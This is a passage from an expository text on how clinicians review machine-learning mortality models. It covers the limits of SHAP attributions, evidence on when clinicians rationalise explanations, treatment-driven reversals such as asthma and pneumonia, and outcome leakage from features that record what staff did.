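Someone then uses the contributions for one patient to choose between two descriptions of how the model responds to small changes in a feature, such as "the risk rises" and "the risk stays the same". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any rule the person might use:

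specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's success rates when the second and first descriptions are true, respectively. Random guessing already achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee anything better. The result needs these assumptions:

- The feature is continuous, and some of the reference group have values outside the small range in question.
- The model could be any member of a flexible family, which includes models that behave as described within that range and follow simple bent lines outside it. Reasonably large neural networks qualify.
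- The rule has to work for every model in the family, so its success rates are those for the worst case.

The theorem doesn't prove that SHAP is wrong about any particular model, and it doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour SHAP recovers correctly. Boosted trees produce steps instead of bent lines, so they don't strictly meet the second assumption, but the lactate example applies to them too.

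Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem also occurs outside the worst case. For one family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the contribution disagrees with the slope of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them about mortality. In almost all the experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and at finding features that the output was sensitive to. Simpler methods based on the local slope sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

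These results count more against patient-level plots than against dependence plots, because the theorem assumes that the reader has the contributions for a single patient. In the lactate model, a dependence plot with enough patients would trace the whole curve, including the part between 4 and 5. When many features interact, the plot mixes different curves together and isn't guaranteed to show how the model behaves.

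Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct test: change the feature and run the model again. In one of their calculations, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for sensitivity to a 5% change. The check never gives a false positive and finds over 90% of real effects, provided the output can't change too steeply. A hospital could similarly change the insurance entry for a sample of real patients and record how much each prediction changes. This tests whether the model relies on the entry, although the developers still have to avoid creating patient records that couldn't exist.

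### The same patients under another exact method

Even when SHAP values are calculated exactly, there is still a choice about what they should measure. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method called Eject, which uses the Shapley formula with a different v(S). Eject follows the patient's path down each tree, stops at the first split on a hidden feature, and returns the value at that point, whereas Tree SHAP would continue down both branches. Under Eject, a feature gets zero if the patient's path never reaches a split that uses it.

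Campbell and colleagues compared Tree SHAP with Eject on a boosted tree model of death within ten years. They used 27 features from NHANES I, with 500 people for training and 659 for validation, and the model was 83% accurate. Tree SHAP showed that higher pulse pressure went with lower predicted risk, and that both low and high lymphocyte counts went with higher predicted risk. These trends were less clear under Eject. For six of the patients the model predicted would die, Tree SHAP's values for age were about 50% larger than Eject's. For one of those six, the two methods also gave different features as the most important.

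A clinician might well question a model that treats high pulse pressure as a good sign, but might not notice the pattern on an Eject plot. Campbell and colleagues suspect that Tree SHAP's clearer trends come partly from branches that the patient never reaches. They found almost no difference between the original and interventional versions of Tree SHAP. The choice between them may therefore matter less in practice than the blood-test example suggests, at least for features that the trees use.

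Eject also has a weakness, because its values depend on the layout of the tree. In Model A, the earlier example with fever and cough, both symptoms affect the prediction in the same way, but the tree splits on fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, Eject would give fever 40 and cough 20, whereas SHAP gives each 30. If the developers rearranged the tree to split on cough first, without changing any prediction, the Eject values would swap.

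### When retraining changes the answer

Because the two blood tests always agree, the model can predict equally well from either. If the developers retrained it with a different random seed, it might use the second test instead of the first, and interventional SHAP would then reverse their ranking.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of interchangeable, correlated features can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also warn that the conclusion of a SHAP audit for proxy discrimination can change with the random seed. The risk is greatest when two features are near-duplicates and should be smaller for race and insurance, which usually carry different information.

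One proposed remedy is to average the SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report ties. In the blood-test example, each test would get about 0.1, the same as under conditional SHAP. But a hospital normally uses one model, and that model may depend entirely on one of the tests. Reviewers who see only the average haven't examined the model that will make the predictions.

Developers can also treat correlated features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that assigning contributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one correlated group, and that assigning them to groups can avoid the problem. In the blood-test example, the pair of tests gets 0.2 under both conditional and interventional SHAP, even if the model outputs 0.9 for the impossible patient. A group contribution is enough if the tests measure the same thing, but it doesn't help with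 race and insurance, because the reviewer needs to know which of the two the model uses.

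## What it means for a clinician to endorse a feature

Once a plot has shown that a model relies on a feature, a clinician has to decide whether it should. Endorsing the feature means judging that the model uses it in a medically sound way that suits the model's purpose. That takes five separate judgements:

1. There is good reason to think the feature matters for the outcome.
2. It moves the prediction in the right direction.
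3. The shape of its effect is right, including any threshold or U-shape.
4. Staff will have its value when the model makes the prediction.
5. Using it is acceptable for this purpose.

A feature can pass some of these tests and fail others. *Supporting long-term condition management*, which describes the 12-month mortality model for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), also describes a model of hospital readmission within 90 days. One of its features was the patient's longest respiratory hospital stay in the past year. Long stays suggest severe disease, so the feature plainly matters. But in an early version of the model, longer stays lowered the predicted risk. The clinicians found this odd, and the data scientists discovered that they had counted the 90 days from admission instead of discharge. Patients still in hospital after 90 days couldn't be readmitted in that time,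 so the model associated very long stays with a lower risk of readmission.

Few clinicians would object to metastatic cancer as a feature of a mortality model. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) uses this feature but takes it from discharge codes, which hospitals assign at the end of a stay. A doctor may know about the cancer on the first day, but the code wouldn't be available to the model yet.

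Views on which features are acceptable can change even when the medical facts don't. The COPD developers left out a Scottish index of neighbourhood deprivation because they worried that the models would pick up confounding social effects. They now recommend including such features. Leaving them out can also bias a model, and it prevents reviewers from seeing their influence on the plot.

SHAP plots don't show when staff record a feature's value, so the developers have to tell the reviewers. Whether a feature is acceptable is partly a value judgment, and patients may have as much to contribute to it as doctors.

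### Familiar names, different models

Reviewers often start with the list of top features, but they can learn little from the names, as Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022) show in *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*. They trained four models to predict death in hospital on the eICU database of American intensive-care patients from 2014 and 2015. About 10% of the patients died. All four models used the same patients and the same features, mostly those of APACHE IV, an established severity score. For each vital sign and blood test, the feature was the worst value in the first 24 hours, meaning the one furthest from a reference value.

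Two of the models combine many decision trees. Adaptive boosting builds the trees one after another, as XGBoost does, while a random forest trains them separately. The third model is a logistic regression, and the fourth, naive Bayes, treats the features as independent among patients with the same outcome.

The models broadly agreed on which features mattered. Age, ventilation and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness on which lower is worse, were important in all four, and temperature was always in the top twelve. There were some exceptions, such as the much greater weight that naive Bayes gave to carbon dioxide in the blood. The models differed more in how they used the features:

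| Model | AUC | Temperatures that lowered the predicted risk | Effect of a low white-cell count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.871 | Above about 36°C | Raised risk |
| Adaptive boosting | 0.863 | Above about 36°C | Raised risk |
| Logistic regression | 0.855 | Above about 36°C | Lowered risk |
| Naive Bayes | 0.816 | About 35.5 to 38°C | Raised risk very slightly |

Doctors worry about patients who are very cold or very hot. Only naive Bayes, which had the lowest AUC, associated both with a higher risk of death. For one patient with a temperature of 40.6°C, temperature was the second-strongest factor towards predicted survival in both the random forest and the logistic regression, but the strongest factor towards predicted death in naive Bayes.

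The logistic regression could only fit a linear relationship between temperature and risk, so if low temperatures raised the predicted risk, high temperatures had to lower it. The random forest could have fitted a U-shaped relationship but didn't. Perhaps too few patients had very high fevers, or perhaps feverish patients in these hospitals did die less often than those with low temperatures. Stenwig and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. A reviewer would need to know the cause before letting the model lower a patient's estimated risk because of a 40.6°C fever.

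A clinician could reasonably endorse the way naive Bayes uses temperature and still reject the model, because a sensible curve doesn't guarantee a good prediction. One patient with a fever survived, but with a cut-off of 50%, naive Bayes predicted death, while logistic regression correctly predicted survival. A second patient died, as all four models predicted, but naive Bayes based its prediction on a high bilirubin level alone, which Stenwig and colleagues considered far too little information.

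The comparison has some weaknesses. Stenwig and colleagues calculated SHAP values in different ways for different models, and estimated those for naive Bayes from only 1,000 samples. They also left the models uncalibrated to make the differences clearer. When the random forest predicted a 60% risk of death, only about 30% of patients died. But these problems are unlikely to explain why fever lowered the predicted risk in three models and raised it in one.

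A clinician who saw only the top features would probably have approved all four models. The bar-chart version of a summary plot adds little to a list of feature names, because it shows only the average size of each feature's contributions. If someone reversed every contribution, so that old age and coma lowered the predicted risk, the bar chart would look the same.

### How reviews are run

The clinicians who reviewed the 12-month COPD mortality model had been involved from the start and had suggested features, including inhaler history, certain other illnesses and the ratio of two types of white blood cell. After the sessions on the SHAP plots, they held a separate approval meeting with the data scientists to review a report that listed every feature and gave the model's performance by age, sex and neighbourhood deprivation. The clinicians approved the model without changes.

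This procedure let the clinicians question the developers directly, and a session of the same kind exposed the error in the readmission model. But clinicians who helped choose the features were unlikely to say that those features didn't matter. The published result is also a group verdict, so readers can't tell whether anyone had doubts about a particular row.

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) reports on three focus groups in which 21 doctors and nurses from a children's intensive care unit discussed five ways of displaying a mortality model's SHAP values for individual patients. The participants compared the explanations with their clinical knowledge, and counterintuitive risk factors made the model less credible to them. They also used charts of the raw measurements to check suspicious values.

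The participants objected, for example, to a high predicted risk based on a low Glasgow Coma Scale score in a child who was sedated and paralysed. A low score normally matters, and it raised the predicted risk as it usually does. But in this child it reflected the drugs, so the participants considered it clinically irrelevant. A reviewer could endorse the feature's row on a summary plot and still object to the model using that feature for some patients.

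The timing of the model's data was also worth questioning. Barda and colleagues used data up to 24 hours before death for children who died, but right up to discharge for survivors. The model therefore compared children a day from death with children about to go home, and staff can't know in advance which of these points a child has reached. Barda and colleagues built the model only to test the displays, but a hospital could make the same mistake in a model meant for use, and a SHAP plot wouldn't show it.

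A third approach is to have clinicians rate each feature separately. In *Patient-Specific Explanations for Predictions of Clinical Outcomes*, Tajgardoon, Samayamuthu and colleagues (2019) did this with a logistic regression that predicted death or severe complications in patients with pneumonia. They explained its predictions with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one patient's prediction and reports the weights. Three physicians reviewed six features for each of 40 patients and marked a feature as wrong if they disagreed with its direction or size.

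The physicians accepted most of the features but disagreed about headache, which appeared in all 30 of the genuine explanations. Two thought it was mildly relevant, and the third thought it wasn't relevant at all. Standard pneumonia severity scores don't include headache, which supports the third physician's view. Excluding headache raises the share of features that a majority accepted from 78% to 93%. A majority must therefore have accepted headache in only one or two of its 30 appearances, perhaps because even the physicians who thought it relevant found its weight too large. If the physicians had reviewed the explanations in a group discussion, they might have recorded only that the explanations were "mostly reasonable".

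### Approving whatever is on the plot

Clinicians know so much medicine that they may be able to justify almost any pattern. They could explain a high temperature that raises the predicted risk as a sign of severe infection, or one that lowers it as a sign that the patient's immune system is responding. A reviewer who would accept either direction isn't testing the model, so their approval isn't evidence that the model is safe.

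Tajgardoon and colleagues' study allows a direct check because 10 of its 40 explanations were fake. In these, the researchers replaced the names and values of the six most important features with those of the six least important but left the weights unchanged. The physicians knew that some explanations were fake, but not which ones. The table shows how many features a majority accepted.

| | Genuine explanations | Fake explanations |
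|---|---|---|
| Patients who died or had severe complications | 73 of 90 (81%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Patients who did not | 68 of 90 (76%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |

The physicians were three times as likely to accept a genuine feature as a fake one for patients who did badly, but accepted both equally often for patients who did well. Tajgardoon and colleagues concluded from the combined figures that reviewers can tell valid explanations from invalid ones, but that seems to be true only for patients who did badly.

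The physicians may have been right about the medicine, since a normal potassium level is a fair reason to expect someone with pneumonia to recover. But it wasn't the reason for the model's prediction, and a reviewer who accepts any reassuring fact can't tell whether a low prediction is sound. Accepting low predictions uncritically is dangerous, as the pneumonia model's low risk estimates for patients with asthma showed.

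This test was small, with only three physicians and five fake explanations in each group. The physicians also knew what had happened to each patient, which probably made it easier to find reasons for the outcome, and they saw only confident predictions that had turned out to be correct. Reviewers of a summary plot usually have another disadvantage, because nobody has warned them that some rows might be wrong.

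Clinicians also tend to like explanations that match their own reasoning. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) showed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, four kinds of explanation for a mortality model that reads admission notes. The favourite, chosen by 15 of them, was a written rationale, which nobody rated as unreasonable. They produced the rationales by giving a separate language model, GPT-4, the note and the predicted outcome and asking for the top reasons for and against. GPT-4 had no access to the mortality model's workings, so its reasons could be medically sound but unrelated to how the model made its prediction.

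The clinicians found the explanations based on attention weights least reasonable. These highlighted words such as "of" and "with", but attention weights were the only method of the four that was specific to the mortality model. This suggests that the clinicians judged explanations mainly by whether the medicine made sense. It doesn't prove that they preferred a false explanation to a true one, because attention weights may not describe a model's reasoning faithfully either.

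In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues tested what happens when explanations conflict. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. In one example, two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert. One method's top reason matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's three reasons did.

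The conflict didn't worry the participants much, as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and one senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Twelve of the 14 linked trust to agreement with their own thinking. One doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth".

This attitude is reasonable at the bedside, since an alert can be useful even if its explanation is poor. But someone reviewing a model before launch needs to be stricter. If two methods give conflicting reasons, at least one may be misleading about what the model relies on, and choosing the more familiar one would hide the problem. Rahman and colleagues also used only cases in which the prediction was right, which a clinician wouldn't know during a real alert.

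Clinicians don't accept everything, though. The COPD team questioned a pattern that linked long hospital stays to fewer readmissions and found the error, when they could easily have credited more thorough treatment. Some of the Australian clinicians said that a plausible explanation could make them rethink their view. The evidence suggests that reviewers sometimes rationalise, especially when a prediction is reassuring, and that their approval is weaker evidence than their objections.

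### Writing expectations down first

One remedy is to have reviewers write down the direction they expect for each feature before they see the plot, so that they can't adjust their expectations to fit the model. Gennatas and colleagues carried out the closest test of this idea, although they used rules instead of SHAP plots.

In one study, researchers trained boosted trees on the records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital and converted the branches into rules. A rule might pick out patients over 75 with systolic blood pressure below 80 and a Glasgow Coma Scale score below 10. A regression then kept the 126 rules most useful for predicting death. For the patients each rule picked out, fifteen clinicians rated the risk relative to all the patients, on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They didn't see how many patients in the group had died. The task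 took them 41 minutes on average.

Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules once by the clinicians' ratings and once by actual death rates. The two rankings agreed well overall. When the researchers sorted the rules into five bands by the clinicians' ratings, the death rate rose from each band to the next. But some rules' positions differed by almost 50 places between the two rankings. The researchers examined the 12 largest disagreements, six in each direction.

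Some of the 12 disagreements were probably the clinicians' mistakes. They overestimated the risk for patients of about 74 or older whose other measurements were fairly good, and underestimated the risk from high levels of urea and bilirubin in the blood, even though earlier research had linked both to death. Gennatas and colleagues attributed six of the disagreements to misjudgements of this kind.

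Another disagreement exposed a coding problem. The clinicians expected patients with very low Glasgow Coma Scale scores to die more often than they did. The database gave the lowest possible score to intubated patients, whose responsiveness staff couldn't assess. Among patients with scores below 8, 28% of those who weren't intubated died, compared with 19% of those who were. The clinicians also overestimated the risk for three other rules that included patients with the lowest scores, so the coding may have affected those too.

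The last two disagreements involved the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio means the lungs are working well, so the clinicians expected a low risk. But the ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. Most patients with a measured ratio had a breathing tube and most of the others didn't, so the ratio had become a proxy for intubation. Among patients with a high ratio, 13% of those with a breathing tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without.

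This ratio was the most important feature in a random forest trained on the same data, and it also best explained the clinicians' answers. A reviewer comparing the two lists of top features would have seen the same feature ranked first on both, even though the clinicians had lung function in mind and the model used the ratio to identify patients with a breathing tube.

The disagreements also helped to improve the model. Removing the rules with the most disagreement made predictions slightly worse on the original data, but better on corrected records of the same patients and on patients from later years. Models built from the rules with more agreement reached their best performance with about 400 training patients, while models built from all the rules needed about 800. But performance fell again when Gennatas and colleagues kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, so clinicians'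 expectations were useful for filtering the rules but could not replace the data.

Later results are more modest. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to predict when children could come off a ventilator. After 25 clinicians rated 46 rules, removing the three with the most disagreement raised the AUC at a second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799. Digitale and colleagues thought this gain was probably too small to matter clinically.

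Their largest disagreement concerned a group of lightly sedated children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. The clinicians thought these children had a better than average chance of coming off it successfully 12 hours later. None did in the training data, but about 40% did at the second hospital. The clinicians may have misunderstood the 12-hour figure, as Digitale and colleagues suggest, or the training data may have been unusual. Either way, a reviewer who deferred to the training data would have been wrong about the second hospital.

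*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) started with 389 rules for predicting when intensive-care patients would become unstable. After clinicians reviewed the rules and the researchers retrained the model, 180 remained. The F1 score, which balances missed events against false alarms, rose from 0.52 to 0.56 on the test patients. Because the review and retraining happened together, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the clinicians.

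These studies support writing expectations down, but they don't show how much this reduces rationalisation, because none had a comparison group of clinicians who saw the death rates first. The method also can't catch a mistake that all the reviewers share, as Digitale and colleagues acknowledge. It tests beliefs about which patients die, which is only part of endorsement. A clinician might correctly predict that deprivation raises the risk of death and still object to using it to decide who gets a bed.

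Reviewers can also start rationalising again once they see a mismatch, by inventing a reason why the data must be right or wrong. Gennatas and colleagues avoided this by rebuilding the patient groups using a newer version of the database, which recorded intubation, and confirming the coding problem with the people who maintain the data.

A hospital could adapt this approach for a summary plot. Before the meeting, each reviewer would get a list of the features and separately write down the expected direction of each feature's effect, any level at which the effect should change, and any objection to using the feature. The developers would note on the list when staff record each value. The group would then look at the plot and use the patients' records to investigate every mismatch with the reviewers' expectations, even if someone had a good explanation for it.

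The developers could also use fakes, as Tajgardoon and colleagues did, by reversing the direction of a few rows. They would warn the reviewers that some rows were reversed and reveal which ones afterwards. If the reviewers accepted eight out of ten genuine rows and seven out of ten reversed ones, their approval would be little evidence that a row was genuine.

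## Patterns that come from treatment and record-keeping

Unlike the rows that developers reverse to test reviewers, some of the strangest rows in real mortality models describe the patients accurately. In one set of hospital records, people with pneumonia died less often if they had asthma. In another, people with normal blood counts died more often if staff took the sample at 4 am. Both patterns come from what staff did, and they can hold up in every test on old records but still cause harm when a hospital acts on them.

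### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

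The project also tested a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Asthma actually raises that risk, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. This is a treatment-driven reversal, in which a dangerous condition predicts survival because patients who have it get more intensive treatment.

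The researchers decided not to try the neural networks on patients. The rule program had found the asthma pattern, so the networks had surely found it too. The researchers could correct for asthma in several ways, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and a network might then learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the coefficient and change it.

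About 20 years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 of these patients, 10.9% of whom had died. They trained a transparent additive model, which sums one visible curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project hadn't recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but hadn't yet confirmed it.

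The asthma case is a strong argument for looking inside a mortality model, but it isn't evidence that SHAP plots work, because the discoveries came from readable rules and the curves of an additive model. Asthma might have been easy to miss on a summary plot, since it could well have ranked outside the top ten features. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a history of asthma reduced the odds of death from pneumonia by 20%, or about −0.22 in log-odds. If one patient in ten had asthma, the average size of its SHAP values in an additive model would be only about 0.04. By comparison, the term for age alone runs from about −0.25 to +0.35 in Caruana and colleagues' model.

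### How a correct prediction becomes a dangerous rule

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 of whom have asthma. The patients with asthma have a 20% risk of dying without intensive care and a 5% risk with it. Everyone else has a 10% risk on an ordinary ward. The hospital sends every patient with asthma to intensive care, so 5 of those 100 die, along with 90 of the other 900.

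A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. The average risk is 9.5%, so asthma's SHAP value is −4.5 percentage points for patients who have it and +0.5 for those who don't.

The hospital then runs short of beds and starts to require a predicted risk of at least 8% for intensive care. Patients with asthma no longer qualify, and 20 of them die instead of 5. If nobody else's care changes, total deaths rise from 95 to 110.

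The hospital needed to know the risk for patients with asthma if they didn't get intensive care. The records can't show this because all of these patients got intensive care, so a better explanation method wouldn't help.

Retraining wouldn't solve the problem either. After a year of the new policy, the recorded death rate for patients with asthma would be 20%. A model trained on those records would predict high risk for them, so they would go back to intensive care, where their death rate would return to 5%. The next retrained model would then predict low risk for them again.

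Hospitals rarely treat all patients with a condition the same way. The table shows what the model would learn if doctors sent only a random subset of patients with asthma to intensive care.

| Share of patients with asthma sent to intensive care | Their death rate | Apparent effect of asthma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Doubles the risk |
| Half | 12.5% | Raises the risk by a quarter |
| Two-thirds | 10% | None |
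| All | 5% | Halves the risk |

The effect of asthma changes direction only if more than two-thirds of these patients get intensive care. If half of them do, asthma still raises the predicted risk, and the dots for patients with asthma are on the right of the plot. A reviewer would probably endorse that row because it matches what clinicians expect. But the predicted risk is 12.5%, far below the 20% that these patients would face without intensive care. Reviewers who look only for features with the wrong sign will notice when treatment reverses an effect, but will approve features whose effect it has only reduced.

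### Forecasting and triage

A reviewer can reasonably endorse the 5% prediction for some purposes. If a patient with asthma is already on the way to intensive care, 5% is the right figure to give the family and to use in planning how many beds the unit will need.

The model also works for comparing hospitals. Suppose another hospital keeps its 100 pneumonia patients with asthma on an ordinary ward, and 20 die. The model predicts 5 deaths, so the hospital's score for this group (actual deaths divided by predicted deaths) is 20 / 5 = 4, which correctly reflects its poor care. A model that used the untreated risk of 20% would predict 20 deaths and give the hospital a score of 1.

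Triage staff need to know a patient's risk without treatment, because they are deciding who gets treated. Lengerich and colleagues call this the underlying risk, and they call the risk that remains after treatment the effective risk. A mortality model trained on ordinary hospital records estimates the effective risk. The plot is the same however the hospital plans to use the model, so the developers have to tell reviewers the intended use and what care the patients in the records received.

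A hospital may also find it hard to keep the uses separate. If a doctor sees a 5% mortality forecast intended for bed planning, they may feel less urgency about moving that patient to intensive care.

### Round-number thresholds

Treatment can also distort the curve for a blood test. Doctors often start a treatment when a result passes a memorable number, so patients just above it get the treatment while patients just below it, who may be almost as ill, don't.

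Lengerich and colleagues first simulated how a treatment threshold affects death rates. If doctors follow the threshold strictly, the death rate drops abruptly at that point. If they follow it loosely, the drop is more gradual and the curve has a hump, with the highest risk just before the level at which most patients get treatment. The researchers then used additive models to look for such patterns in three sets of intensive-care records that one Boston hospital collected over three decades. The largest covered 76,540 hospital stays.

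One example was sodium in the blood, which is normally between 135 and 145 mEq/L. The estimated risk of death increased when sodium rose above 145, as doctors would expect, but started to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower estimated risk than patients at 145. Treatment is a likely explanation for the fall, because in the most recent records staff gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high sodium. If a hospital used such a model to decide whom to treat, it might take treatment away from the patients who needed it most.

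Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, had a similar curve. In the most recent records, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. This reversal was stronger than in the previous set of records, so better treatment can make a model's curve more misleading.

The researchers also analysed pneumonia records from 1987 and 1988 at 78 American hospitals. Creatinine above 5 mg/dL was again associated with better survival. The odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. These appear to be the same records that Caruana and colleagues used, so the two studies' agreement on asthma and chest pain isn't independent confirmation.

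The shape of the curve on a dependence plot can help reviewers spot these patterns. A valley, with the lowest risk in the middle, usually marks the healthy range of a measurement. A hump, where risk rises and then falls, is more suspicious because few conditions become safer as they get worse. Lengerich and colleagues limited their automated search for reversals to humps. On a summary plot, a hump would put the reddest dots closer to zero than some of the paler ones, which is hard to see in a crowded row.

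A hump doesn't prove that treatment is responsible. Few patients have extreme results, so the end of the curve may be noise. Some patients with very high creatinine are on long-term dialysis and may be less ill than someone whose kidneys recently failed. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take prospective studies.

The curves also go out of date. In the oldest Boston records, risk rose steeply as urea, another waste product, went from 20 to 35 mg/dL. In the newer records, the rise was much smaller, probably because treatment had improved. A clinician who endorses a curve from old records may be endorsing a pattern produced by care that the hospital no longer gives.

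### Features that record what staff did

Asthma and creatinine describe the patient, and the treatment that distorts their effect may not appear in the model. Care-process features instead record what staff did or decided, such as ordering a test, starting a ventilator or calling in a specialist. These features can make a model more accurate because staff react to things the database doesn't contain, such as how a patient looks.

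Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to measure how well the fact that a test was ordered predicts survival about three years later. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that whether a patient had the test on record was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, they were more likely to survive. Those 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups.

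They then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind). For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a survival prediction based on age, sex and race. In 118 of those, the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

For example, among patients who had a normal white blood cell count but were tested at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% survived with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with an abnormally high one. Doctors mostly see very sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour suggests that someone was worried about the patient. Patients tested at night were also more likely to be staying in hospital, but that explained only part of the difference.

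Agniel and colleagues used simple models with one kind of test at a time. Their findings show that a model could learn a lot from doctors' concern without using any test results. They don't show that the timing of tests would predict better than the measurements in a full mortality model with dozens of features.

A model that uses the hour of a blood test depends on local habits. If a ward moved its routine blood tests to 4 am, the model would raise the predicted risk for everyone on the ward, even though no patient's condition had changed.

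A clinician would probably ask about "hour of blood test" on a summary plot, but information about staff decisions is harder to notice inside a feature with a clinical name. In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used, a urea level of 0 meant that staff hadn't measured it or had assumed it was normal. Most patients had a 0, and the model gave them a lower risk. On a summary plot, these patients would be blue dots on the left, and a clinician would read the row as "low urea is a good sign". That reading is medically sound, but the model would be responding partly to a doctor's decision that the patient didn't need the test.

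Heart rate had the same problem. It was 0 for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The researchers saw an oddly shaped curve and realised that the data used 0 for every rate in that range. A summary plot, which shows heart rate only as colour, would have made the empty range very hard to see.

### Alarms that repeat the doctor's suspicion

A model that learns from staff decisions may tell staff only what they already know. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) raises this concern about software that recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. The study behind it, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), points out that clinicians may recognise and treat sepsis before the patient meets the definition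 researchers use to mark its start.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. The new orders raise the model's estimate sharply at 1 pm, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 3 pm. An ordinary test would count this as a two-hour early warning, although it came an hour after the doctor had acted. Testing the model only on predictions made before treatment started, as the study's title suggests, would remove this false success. A SHAP plot might show the antibiotics near the top, but it wouldn't show that they came before the estimate rose.

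Developers can also measure the problem directly. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges that doctors often order blood tests because they already suspect something, and so calculates how much the pattern of testing contributed to its model's predictions. Reviewers of a mortality model would find this measurement useful because they can't work it out from the SHAP summary plot.

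### When a feature contains the outcome

Outcome leakage is the use of information that wouldn't be available when the model makes its prediction, or that already reflects the outcome. A care-process feature can cause leakage if staff record it late enough. For example, a prediction made on the second day may fairly use a test order placed on arrival, but not a referral to palliative care made on the fifth day.

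Suppose 1,000 patients enter hospital and 100 die there. By the end of their stay, 80 of the patients who died and 45 of those who survived have a palliative-care entry in their records. A model that uses only this feature gives the 125 patients with an entry a risk of 80 / 125 = 64%. The other 875 get a risk of 20 / 875, or about 2%. On the old records, the model's AUC is 0.875, which is higher than that of most of the models described so far.

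On the day of admission, none of these patients has a palliative-care entry. The model would give all of them a risk of about 2%, although 10% will die. Its AUC would be 0.5, no better than guessing. The excellent score came entirely from information recorded later.

*Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease* (Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten, 2026) tested how much its model depended on features of this kind. The data represented 88,875 hospital stays by people with Alzheimer's disease, 4.7% of which ended in death. Palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders were among the most influential features in the SHAP plot. When the researchers removed both and retrained the model, its AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.811. Another score, which gives more weight to identifying the few patients who die, fell by more than a third.

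The researchers suggest using the smaller model early in the stay and the full one for allocating resources and planning conversations about the goals of care. The first suggestion is sensible in principle, but the smaller model may still have leakage. Its most influential features included respiratory failure, sepsis and kidney injury, which came from diagnosis codes for the whole stay. A patient can develop any of these on the sixth day, after an early prediction has been made. The researchers also chose which diagnoses to consider by listing the most common codes among patients who died, which may favour complications that develop shortly before death.

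The second suggestion is partly circular. A do-not-resuscitate order usually follows a conversation about what the patient wants. If the model uses the order to identify patients who need that conversation, it will tend to pick those who have already had it.

A do-not-resuscitate order often reflects a doctor's belief that the patient is likely to die, but it can also affect the outcome, because staff won't attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops. The model can't separate these two reasons for the higher death rate. Alkam and colleagues rightly warn against reading their result as evidence that palliative care increases the risk of death.

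### A ventilator that nearly gives the answer

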